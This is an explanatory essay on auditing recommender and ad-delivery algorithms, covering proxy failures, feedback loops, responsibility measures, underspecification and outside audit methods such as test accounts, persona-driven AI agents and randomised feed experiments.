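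George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three co-authors tested whether unpleasant content raises engagement. They asked 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of these users for six weeks in the summer of 2022. The researchers counted a post as toxic if an algorithm predicted that at least two in ten people would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers described the experiment in 2025 in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

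When the extension hid toxic material, people used the platforms less. On Facebook they spent about 9% less time per day and saw and clicked on fewer adverts. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. The platforms' algorithms continued to select as much toxic material for these users as for everyone else, so the extension had to keep hiding it.

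Lower engagement doesn't show whether people were better off, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants, varying the toxicity of the posts each person saw. People shown more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. To measure how unpleasant participants found the posts, the researchers also asked how much money they would want for a future task that involved reading similar ones. The results were mixed, with some toxic posts lowering welfare. This supports the modest claim that more clicks don't always mean greater welfare, but it doesn't show that people would generally be happier without toxic posts.

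Later evidence suggests that the effect on engagement may not hold everywhere. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering didn't change how much people took part in conversations, how much offensive content they wrote or how often they visited. Nextdoor users may differ from people willing to install a research extension, and the extension's low threshold probably hid many posts that were only slightly rude. A regulator should be wary of assuming that every platform profits from hostility.

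### When the proxy carries old inequalities with it

A proxy can also fail because of how other institutions have treated people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, aiming to find those with the greatest health needs. The developers trained the algorithm to predict healthcare costs, which insurers already record and which usually rise when people are ill.

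The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

Because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses on average than White patients but cost only 12% more. An algorithm could have predicted those costs perfectly and still ranked patients' needs incorrectly. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

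Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, its objective function and the patients' later health records. With only the scores and health records, they could have measured the gap but would have had to guess its cause. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 article, reports that the team later developed a fairer and more accurate version. It adds that the original findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre, although the team considered the tool typical of the industry.

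In online advertising, prices as well as predictions decide who sees what. Facebook chooses which advert to show through an automatic auction. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that each advert's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, plus a rating of the advert's quality.

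In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts to study how the platform delivers them. They first ran identical adverts to the same target audience with different budgets. The audience was over 55% male for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% male for the most expensive. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a campaign with a low budget loses more of those auctions. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach a smaller share of women without intending to.

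The researchers then varied the adverts' content. A bodybuilding advert could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and a cosmetics advert could reach an audience that was over 90% female. To test whether users' reactions caused this, they made the images so transparent that people saw only a white square, although software could still read them. Delivery still differed, which suggests that Facebook's software classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

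Adverts for real jobs and housing also reached skewed audiences, despite identical targeting. In the most extreme case, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. Adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. These figures cover only the researchers' own adverts, so they can't show how common such skews are.

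### What happened after the advertising audits

In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender and certain kinds of location. The settlement left the delivery algorithm in place. According to Imana and colleagues, a later audit still found demographic bias in the tools Facebook offered for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers.

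In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, reached a settlement with the US Department of Justice that did cover delivery. Meta built a "Variance Reduction System", which raises or lowers an advertiser's bids to bring the audience of a housing advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. It measures the gap as

½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

added up over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of the views go to men and 60% to women, the gap is 0.1, or 10%. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, Meta had to keep the gap below 10% by gender for 91.7% of adverts and by estimated race for 81%.

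Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running 36 pairs of otherwise identical adverts, with the system active for one in each pair. They turned it on by labelling adverts for other products as housing adverts. In each of the 18 relevant pairs, the racial gap was above 10% for the advert without the system and below 10% for the advert with it. This result is slightly weaker than it looks because the researchers couldn't see the eligible shares. They estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts that used the system, which makes those adverts likely to appear close to the target.

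Their findings about cost don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using an advert for a hair product, both demographic groups saw less of it.

The settlement had replaced one proxy with another that left out important goods, including cost and the total number of people reached. The formula counts views rather than people, so an advert shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced by sex. Imana and colleagues tried dividing the advertiser's budget between groups instead, and found that this reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system. The loss of reach therefore resulted from how Meta met the target and was not necessary for fairness.

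Meta also said it had extended the system to job and credit adverts. In a small test with one advert and three audiences, the job and credit labels barely changed delivery. With those labels, the audience reached was 55–60% Black, compared with 60–65% without the system and 43–44% under the housing label. The settlement's targets apply only to housing.

### How the results become the next round of data

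In the health and advertising cases, the inequality existed before the algorithm. A recommender can also create a difference through a *feedback loop*, in which its outputs change the behaviour it later learns from.

In an invented example, two new creators make equally good videos, and 10% of viewers would like each creator's work. The app shows each to 100 people. By luck, the first gets 12 likes and the second gets 8. The app then gives the next 1,000 views to the first creator, who has the higher rate and gets about 100 more likes. The first creator's measured rate falls to 10.2%, which is close to the truth, while the second's stays too low at 8% because the app doesn't show those videos to anyone else.

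De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe how such feedback loops affect both creators and users. The system gives more promotion to creators who get early engagement, which makes it harder for newcomers to be noticed. Creators also learn what the system rewards and move towards emotional or sensational formats, so the loop changes which videos are made as well as the order in which they are shown.

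For users, the feed may keep offering material close to what they already like, which can narrow what they see and push their opinions further apart. Another loop affects people whom the model predicts poorly. They get worse recommendations and use the service less, so the company collects less data about them and its predictions stay poor. (Sellers' pricing algorithms face a related problem, because they learn from a market that their own prices help to change.)

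Users can also influence one another. In the browser-extension experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts then wrote less toxic posts, which could reduce the toxicity their friends saw. The Nextdoor trials found no such change. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports another large experiment, found that users shared fewer toxic posts mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall, and only partly because they were less inclined to share toxic ones. An auditor who counted only toxic shares could mistake a drop in viewing for a change in users' willingness to share toxic posts.

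These loops make one-off repairs unreliable. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that a company can correct an imbalance and see it return, because the process that produced it is still running. They also argue that fairness can improve a platform's performance over time, for example by keeping creators who would otherwise leave. Their case rests largely on mathematical models, so it is a reason to run longer tests but not a forecast for any particular platform.

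### When engagement does track value

A platform could reply that people mostly watch things because they like them. This is often true, and the models above allow for it.

Kleinberg and colleagues show when the reply holds in their model. Maximising engagement gives users nearly the best available result if no content is very moreish and all of it offers roughly equal value per item. If *p* never exceeds α and the average value of an item always stays within β of some typical value *v*₀, the user loses at most

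2β × (average items viewed on the best feed) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α).

If α and β are both 0.1, the typical value is 2, and people view five items in the best feed, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a net value of roughly 5.

Engagement can also be a good guide for a while. Suppose that more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, with *v* equal to 2 + 0.8*p* and the other numbers as before. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the visit and increases the net value from 5 to 6. The net value falls back to 5 at *p* = 0.75 and reaches zero at about *p* = 0.9. A company that began with dull content would be right to pursue engagement at first, but not indefinitely.

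These conditions concern only the person using the feed. Job adverts can interest everyone who sees them and still never reach most of the women who would have applied.

A company can get some idea of whether engagement serves its users by asking them how they felt about a session and comparing their answers with its length. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement is a safe target rather than to rank every video. Turning off autoplay provides another check. Raghavan suggests that if people watch much less of one kind of video when they have to choose the next one, that kind may be particularly moreish.

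## Why an outcome is hard to trace back to a design choice

Surveys and autoplay tests can indicate that a company's feed serves people badly, but they don't identify the decision responsible. Suppose an auditor has established that the video app showed a teenager twelve distressing videos in a row. Tracing that run to a design choice is difficult even with the company's full cooperation. More computing time or better access would remove some of the difficulties, but others would remain even if both were unlimited.

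### Two routes to the same video

Large recommenders often use several methods at once, known as *retrieval routes*, to find candidates, which a ranking model then puts in order. For example, one route might retrieve videos that are popular nearby, and another might retrieve videos similar to those the user has watched. Both might retrieve the same self-harm video, which the ranking model then puts at the top.

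| Popularity route | Similarity route | Does the teenager see the video? |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Yes |
| Off | On | Yes |
| On | Off | Yes |
| Off | Off | No |

The simplest test of causation is the counterfactual test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. An engineer switches off the popularity route, sees that the video still reaches the teenager, and concludes that the route was not the cause. Switching off only the similarity route gives the same result. The test therefore identifies neither route as a cause, although the video needed at least one of them to reach the teenager.

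The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, repair the test by allowing other changes first. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes that leave the outcome in place. Its *degree of responsibility* is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed. Once the similarity route is off, the popularity route decides whether the teenager sees the video, so *k* is 1 and the popularity route scores 1/2. The similarity route also scores 1/2. If only one route had nominated the video, *k* would be 0 and that route would score 1.

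Chockler and Halpern use an election as an example. If a candidate wins 11–0, each voter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that voter's switch could change the result. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters scores 1. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares of the blame.

Now suppose that the similarity route is only a backup, which the app runs when the popularity route is off. The table would be the same, but the backup never ran, so it did nothing to put the video in the feed. It should score 0, and under the full definition it does. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle, but it isn't a cause, because his rock never hit it. The popularity route, like Suzy's throw, scores 1 if the auditor allows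 for a case in which the backup is available but fails to deliver the video, and 1/2 otherwise. Switching routes on and off doesn't show whether a route is a backup or runs every time, so the auditor also needs a log of which routes ran.

The score also ignores some differences in how much factors contribute. Suppose the similarity route needs both a viewing history and a model that compares videos. To keep the video out, the engineer has to switch off the popularity route and either of those two parts. All three factors score 1/2, even though the engineer has to switch off the popularity route in either case. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) raises this objection and proposes a measure based on the Shapley value, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of changing them. The Shapley value is 2/3 for the popularity route and 1/6 for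 each of the other two factors. These figures would be more useful to an engineer deciding what to repair first, but a score above zero is enough for someone asking only whether the comparison model played any part.

The main limit is the number of tests required. Nine routes that can each be on or off have 512 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Testing one route at a time requires far fewer tests, but in the experiments in *FunnelAudit* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), it found at most 7.45% of the cases in which a component bore some responsibility. Outsiders who cannot switch anything off lack the access to run these tests.

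### The effect depends on the comparison

The obvious alternative to a route is to switch it off, but a reply weight of 10 has no obvious alternative, because the company could have set it to 3 or zero, or ranked posts in some other way. The figures below are invented.

| Feed | Share of hostile posts |
|---|---|
| Reply weight of 10 (in use) | 6% |
| Reply weight of 3 | 4% |
| Ranked by predicted clicks | 9% |

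Whether a single weight looks harmful therefore depends on what it is compared with, as it does for a whole feed. The same weight looks harmful compared with a weight of 3 and harmless compared with a feed ranked by clicks, so the claim that "the algorithm caused it" is incomplete without a stated alternative. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not show which one to report.

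Li and colleagues deal with this by requiring whoever commissions an audit to fix one alternative for each component in advance. They point out that two audits of the same list can produce different judgments if the people commissioning them choose different alternatives.

The auditor also has to specify which part of the system changes. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) write a recommendation as *A*(*D*, *τ*), where *A* is the algorithm, *D* is the data it learned from and *τ* is the information it has about the user. A feed full of dog videos could come from an algorithm that narrows people's choices or from a user who ignores everything else.

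Two proposed tests help separate these explanations. *Reachability* is the highest probability that a given item will appear after a limited number of changes to the user's own history. *Stability* is how much one user's recommendations can change when a few other users' data change. If no plausible change to the teenager's history would bring back ordinary videos, that would be evidence of a fault in the system. But both tests keep the same algorithm, so neither shows the effect of maximising viewing time instead of something else.

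People often judge what caused an event by comparing it with what normally happens. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of cause that takes normality into account. This approach is less helpful for a feed, because there is no agreed normal state to compare it with. An auditor who wants to trace a decision can instead compare the options that the decision-makers considered. If minutes show that a team chose between weights of 3 and 10, comparing the outcomes under each weight measures the effect of the team's choice. A regulator who wants to know whether users would be better off without personalised ranking might prefer to compare the feed with a chronological one.

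This limit is one of principle, because no evidence about the system can determine which baseline to use. An auditor can manage it fairly easily by naming the baseline, explaining the choice and reporting the result for several alternatives, each of which requires another test.

### One objective, many possible models

Even with an agreed baseline, the objective function may not determine what the system does. Suppose the videos that hold teenagers' attention longest are both sad and long, and sad videos in the app's data are nearly always long. One model might learn to rely on sadness and another on length. Neither the objective nor the data would favour one over the other, because both would predict viewing time equally well. If creators then began to post short, sad clips, only the sadness model would promote them.

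In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem *underspecification*. A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. The rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.2 and *D* is 10, but also if β is 0.6 and *D* is 2, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But in the standard model they use, the share of the population infected at once would peak at about 15% in the first case and about 1.5% in the second.

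To look for the same problem in larger models, researchers repeated the training and changed only the *random seed*, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the model's starting values. Fifty image classifiers trained this way had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Similarly, 100 versions of a language model were about equally good at judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, but the correlation between their gender associations for different occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

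Recommenders show a similar pattern. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) reports that changing the random seed almost always altered standard performance measures by less than 1%, yet produced considerably different rankings. The result was more extreme in drug screening, where *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) reports that models differing only in their seed shared an average of about two of their ten top-ranked molecules. Neither result comes from a live commercial feed, where later stages might reduce or increase the differences.

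The problem also affects *reward models*, which predict human approval and provide the score used to train chatbots. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that 25 of them performed similarly on familiar data but diverged on new data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models built on the same language model and trained on the same data disagreed about how much better one answer was than another. The choice of language model matters too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds lasting differences between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. An engineer might choose between Llama and Gemma for price or convenience and never record the choice as a decision about values.

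There is some evidence that scale helps. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions grew closer together again across random seeds late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did. Rare words converged less reliably than common ones. However, similar predictions on average don't guarantee similar behaviour in unusual cases, and D'Amour and colleagues still found underspecification in a large image model trained on far more data than their standard one.

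An auditor therefore has to compare groups of models. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that distressing videos make up 8% of what the deployed model shows to teenagers. The auditor retrains it twenty times to maximise viewing time, and the average share is 4%. Another twenty models, trained on users' survey answers, average 3%. Changing the objective therefore lowers the share by about one point. Most of the other four points come from which of many possible models the company happened to get. Examining which inputs influenced the deployed model wouldn't avoid the problem, since *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that explanations of equally good models often conflict about which inputs mattered.

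This argument can also count against a company that uses it as an excuse. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that applicants may have grounds to question a loan refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that an accurate model picked at random may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one available. In such cases, the company could have chosen a less harmful model with little or no loss of accuracy if it had looked for one.

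D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check specific behaviours that ordinary accuracy tests miss, and extra criteria for choosing among models that score equally well. For the video app, a stress test might measure how often each candidate model recommends several distressing videos in a row. Retraining a large model many times is expensive, and only someone with the company's data and training code can do it. Even with that access, an auditor cannot work out from an underspecified objective alone which model training produced.

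### The system has changed since

Suppose the teenager's parents complain in March about a run of videos in January. The app retrains its model every week, so newer versions have replaced the one that chose those videos. The company has also edited the ranking weights, several creators have deleted their uploads, and the teenager now mostly watches football. The auditor sets up a test account and finds nothing unusual, but can't tell from that result whether the company fixed a problem or there never was one.

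*Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (2022) reports that a minimal change to the training data altered the top ten recommendations of every user, including users unconnected with the change. The experiments used a fixed random seed, so chance in training could not explain the result. A company that kept its code but deleted one day of training data could not count on rebuilding an earlier model.

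Published code goes out of date in the same way. X's August 2026 weights seem to include its July change to replies, so they could mislead someone trying to explain a feed from June. A feed can also change during a study. Critics of experiments on Facebook during the 2020 US election objected that Meta had changed its feed in the same period.

*Why am I seeing this?* (Guidotti, Patania and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing audits fall short when recommenders change over time, and proposes inferring the recommender from what users did. The method trains several models of user behaviour, each with a different assumed recommender, and checks which one best predicts the recorded behaviour. In tests on simulated data based on academic co-authorship, the correct recommender gave the best fit in most conditions. The exceptions involved a comparison model that used future information, which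 no real recommender could have.

This approach might help an investigator who has old activity records but no access to the old system. But it can only choose among the recommenders that the investigator thinks to include, and it is far from recovering a single weight. Saved copies of the model, the settings, the candidate videos and the user's history from the time of the complaint would be much stronger evidence. Whether these copies exist depends mostly on storage costs, and an outside auditor would also need access to them.

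An auditor with a saved copy of a video recommender could run it with a different objective and see which video it would have offered a user next. The auditor couldn't see how the user would have reacted, though, and that reaction would have influenced the video after that. Even in principle, there is no way to observe how one person's past would have gone under a different objective. An experiment on current users can estimate the objective's average effect, but only for today's users and today's system.

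### Many hands

At the video app, a product manager chose viewing time as the measure of success. An engineer on another team built the model that predicts it, and a moderator reads complaints about self-harm videos. The manager sees viewing time rising, and the engineer sees accurate predictions. The moderator sees the harm but doesn't know that the ranking changed a week before the complaints began. None of them could explain to an auditor what happened, even if all three answered honestly.

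When many people contribute to a computer system, it is hard to hold any one of them accountable for the harm it does. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in the 1990s as the problem of "many hands". In 2022 A. Feder Cooper, Nissenbaum and two co-authors examined the same problem in machine learning, where a team may also depend on data and models from other organisations.

The degree of responsibility does little to divide the blame. Suppose the distressing run required both a high weight on viewing time and a filter that let the videos through. Changing either would have prevented it, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern separately define the *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected given what they believed before acting. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets. If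 none of them knows which, the one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

At the video app, the engineer who raised the weight on viewing time might have thought the filter had a 2% chance of failing, which would make the engineer's degree of blame 0.02. The moderator, after reading dozens of complaints, might have put the chance at 90%, but had no say over the weight. If the engineer should have read the complaints first, the appropriate figure could be 0.9. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have considered what people believed beforehand, what they should have believed, and what they believed afterwards. They also acknowledge that their measure ignores a person's intentions and other options, both of which matter morally.

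A register of who owns each component would give an auditor somewhere to start. Li and colleagues build one into their method, although they had to assign the roles themselves because public datasets don't identify owners. To find out what an owner knew, the auditor also needs complaint logs, test reports, messages and interviews, which together might show that a warning reached someone before a decision. The company holds most of this material, so the difficulty is mainly getting access to it. But if nobody ever compared the complaints with the date of the ranking change, even full access wouldn't show that anyone knew of the connection, and the auditor would have to ask whose job it should have been to look for it.

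## Auditing from outside with test accounts, donated data and field experiments

Auditors who have none of a company's records can gather their own evidence. They can open accounts on the video app and record what it recommends, ask real users for copies of their feeds, or pay people to use a different feed for a few weeks. The methods differ in what the auditor controls, and therefore in what each can establish.

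| Method | What the auditor controls | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What the account does and what its profile says | How recommendations change with a user's profile or actions | How real people react |
| Donated feeds | Whom to recruit and what to ask them | What real users saw and what they thought of it | Why they saw it |
| Browser extensions that alter a feed | Which posts appear on the screen, and in what order | How people respond to a specified change | How the platform's own system would adapt to the change |
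| Random assignment to existing feeds | Which of the platform's feeds each person uses | The effect of one whole feed compared with another | Which part of the feed caused the effect |

A company may also behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it.

### Test accounts that like and skip

*AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents. Of these, 43% said that TikTok had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle choice. Their answers can't establish why TikTok showed it to them, because people forget what they watched or searched for months earlier. An auditor using a test account knows everything the account has done.

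Le and colleagues designed software to find out which actions steer TikTok towards a chosen kind of video. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. The program can skip, watch, like, bookmark or repost each video. A classifier then scores the next video from 0 to 1 on how closely it matches a topic and on how negative it is. The reward is

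1 − *d*/√2,

where *d* is the distance between the video's two scores and the target scores, and √2 is the largest possible distance. Suppose the target is 1 for mental health and 1 for negativity. A video that scores 0.9 and 0.8 earns about 0.84, while a cheerful cat video that scores 0.1 on both earns 0.1.

On TikTok, the researchers replaced this full version with a fixed rule. Each account liked every video that the classifier matched to the target and skipped the rest. The full version would have needed thousands of videos for each topic, at about 30 seconds per video, and TikTok sometimes stopped the accounts from watching more. The researchers showed each account at least 100 videos, aiming for it to have liked four of the last ten. The account then scrolled through another 50 without liking any. A control account scrolled without liking any videos at all.

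There were eight experiments, including the control. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos had received about three times as many of them as the control account, and one that liked sports had received about twice as many. Liking sad videos on any subject made no discernible difference. Four more accounts combined sadness with a subject (pets, cats, the weather or mental health) and got 1.5 to 2 times as much matching content as the control. The mental health account had received twice as much when it reached its goal, after about 125 videos, and three times as much by the end, although it had stopped liking anything. Its videos dealt with body image, bereavement, depression and self-harm.

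A regulator could use this kind of test to check whether a teenager can escape distressing videos by skipping them. The mental health result suggests that 50 skips may not be enough. But each result comes from one account, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The results also depend heavily on the classifier. Le and colleagues checked it by hand on 126 videos, half of them about mental health. It recognised 87% of the mental health videos but wrongly flagged 26% of the others. If an ordinary feed of 200 videos contained ten about mental health, a classifier with those rates would flag about nine of the ten, along with 49 of the other 190, so most of its matches would be wrong. The real error rate was probably lower, because the researchers used a stricter threshold for the mental health account and also required the videos to be sad. However, the classifier did poorly on videos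 with self-harm hashtags, which an auditor of the video app would most need to recognise.

The same classifier chose which videos to like and counted the mental health videos. If it mistook sad songs for mental health content, the account would like sad songs, TikTok would show it more of them, and the count of "mental health" videos would rise. An auditor could avoid this by having the final videos labelled by people who don't know which account received them.

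### AI agents as matched accounts

If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old see different posts, the platform may be responding to their ages or to what each of them reads. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two by giving many accounts on X the same instructions and changing only the personal details that X could see or infer. For a fixed way of behaving, π, the effect of changing a detail from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

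E[*Y* | *s*₁, π] − E[*Y* | *s*₀, π],

where *Y* is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in the feed. When an auditor compares two real users, π usually changes as well.

The researchers wrote 14 personas, using census data and a survey-based classification of American political views. They gave each persona to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and used it to decide whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts, split at random into four groups of 20. In one group, the profile matched the persona. In the others, they changed the age, the gender suggested by the display name, or the location suggested by the internet address.

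All 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The schedule gave each account eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on X's algorithmic "For You" feed and half on its chronological "Following" feed. Together the accounts recorded more than 200,000 views of posts. The table gives the average shares in the Following feed and the relative change in For You. (The middle column follows from the other two.)

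| Kind of post | Share of Following | Share of For You | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1% (not significant) |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |

Toxic posts show the largest relative change, but this amounts to only 1.5 extra posts in every 100. For You contained 80.3% more toxic posts than Following for left-leaning personas, but the difference was not significant for right-leaning ones. Both groups saw more right-leaning posts in For You, and right-leaning personas also saw 17% fewer left-leaning posts there.

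Changing the age, gender or location made little difference on average. Two of 18 estimates were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. However, opposite effects can cancel out in an average. If a male name raised the share of left-leaning posts by three points for one persona and lowered it by three for another, the average effect would be zero. When Morosini and colleagues estimated effects for each persona separately, 26 of 252 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Joint tests of the persona effects also made chance an unlikely explanation for each of the six outcomes they measured. This is reasonable evidence that X responded to the details, but 20 accounts per group are too few to identify which users were affected.

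GPT-4o may not react to posts as people do. This affects comparisons between matched accounts less than the figures in the table, because the accounts all use the same model and a constant bias cancels out. The figures come from feeds that X adjusted to GPT-4o's reactions. The researchers also told the model to act on at least one post in every five, and X may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

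The table also doesn't compare X's algorithm with a feed free of algorithmic influence. Before the experiment, the model selected accounts to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so X's recommendations influenced the chronological feed too.

### What an average of 151 audits means

A meta-analysis of 151 audits estimated that potentially harmful content made up about 8–10% of recommendations on average. That average depends on which accounts the auditors studied, so it can't be taken as the share in an ordinary person's feed.

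Suppose (the figures are invented) that harmful videos make up 30% of recommendations for people who seek them out and 1% for everyone else. If one user in 100 seeks them out, and everyone watches the same number of videos, then 1.29% of all recommendations are harmful. But if auditors set up a quarter of their test accounts to seek harmful videos, harmful videos will average 8.25% of their accounts' recommendations. Auditors may have good reason to choose this mix, such as learning what happens to vulnerable users, but the average then depends on the mix they chose.

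Like YouTube's violative view rate, this average doesn't show how harmful recommendations cluster. If each video had an independent 9% chance of being harmful, the chance that a given run of twelve would all be harmful would be about one in 3.5 trillion. An app that shows a teenager twelve distressing videos in a row must be concentrating such videos on particular people or at particular times. A regulator concerned about these runs needs the distribution of exposure across users, including the most exposed 1%.

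Audits may also define harm differently, so an average can combine misleading health claims with encouragement to self-harm. The 8–10% figure is a share of recommendations without a baseline for comparison, so it does not estimate the effect of recommenders. It does suggest that auditors who look for potentially harmful recommendations can find many of them.

### Asking users what they wanted to see

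People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed may simply reflect their choices. Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate those choices from the algorithm's selections. Between 11 and 27 February 2023 they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

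The researchers measured differences between the feeds in standard deviations, that is, relative to the usual variation between tweets. Participants judged the algorithm's tweets to be angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 each. After reading the algorithm's tweets, participants felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

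Participants preferred the algorithm's tweets only slightly overall, by 0.06, and liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. Engagement ranking kept people on Twitter for longer, so the audit suggests that, at least for politics, the feed was better at holding people's attention than at showing them what they said they wanted.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's engagement-based feed. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed.

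A company that replaced engagement with users' stated preferences might therefore reduce anger while showing people fewer opposing views. As a possible remedy, the researchers broke ties between tweets with equal scores by choosing those without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced such hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. Both alternative feeds drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, whereas Twitter could have chosen from far more.

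Milli and colleagues published the audit in PNAS Nexus in 2025. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also read every tweet closely enough to answer questions about it, which people scrolling through a feed seldom do. The audit gives good evidence of what Twitter's algorithm selected in February 2023, but it can't show whether the effects on people's feelings lasted.

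### Switching the algorithm on and off

Researchers can study how a feed affects people over weeks by randomly assigning them to different feeds. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

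Bagchi and colleagues later objected that Meta had altered its algorithm during the study. Temporary emergency measures around the election reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, which served as the comparison for the chronological one. Suppose, for example, that misinformation normally makes up 6% of the algorithmic feed and 5% of the chronological feed, but the emergency measures cut the algorithmic feed's share to 4%. Researchers comparing the two feeds during that period would conclude that the algorithm reduces misinformation, although it normally increases it.

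The researchers published a reply, and the objection doesn't invalidate the randomised comparison. Both groups used the platforms during the same weeks, so the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect of the feed Meta was running at the time. But it doesn't show what effect Meta's usual feed would have had, which is a serious limitation for readers who want to know whether engagement ranking affects politics in general.

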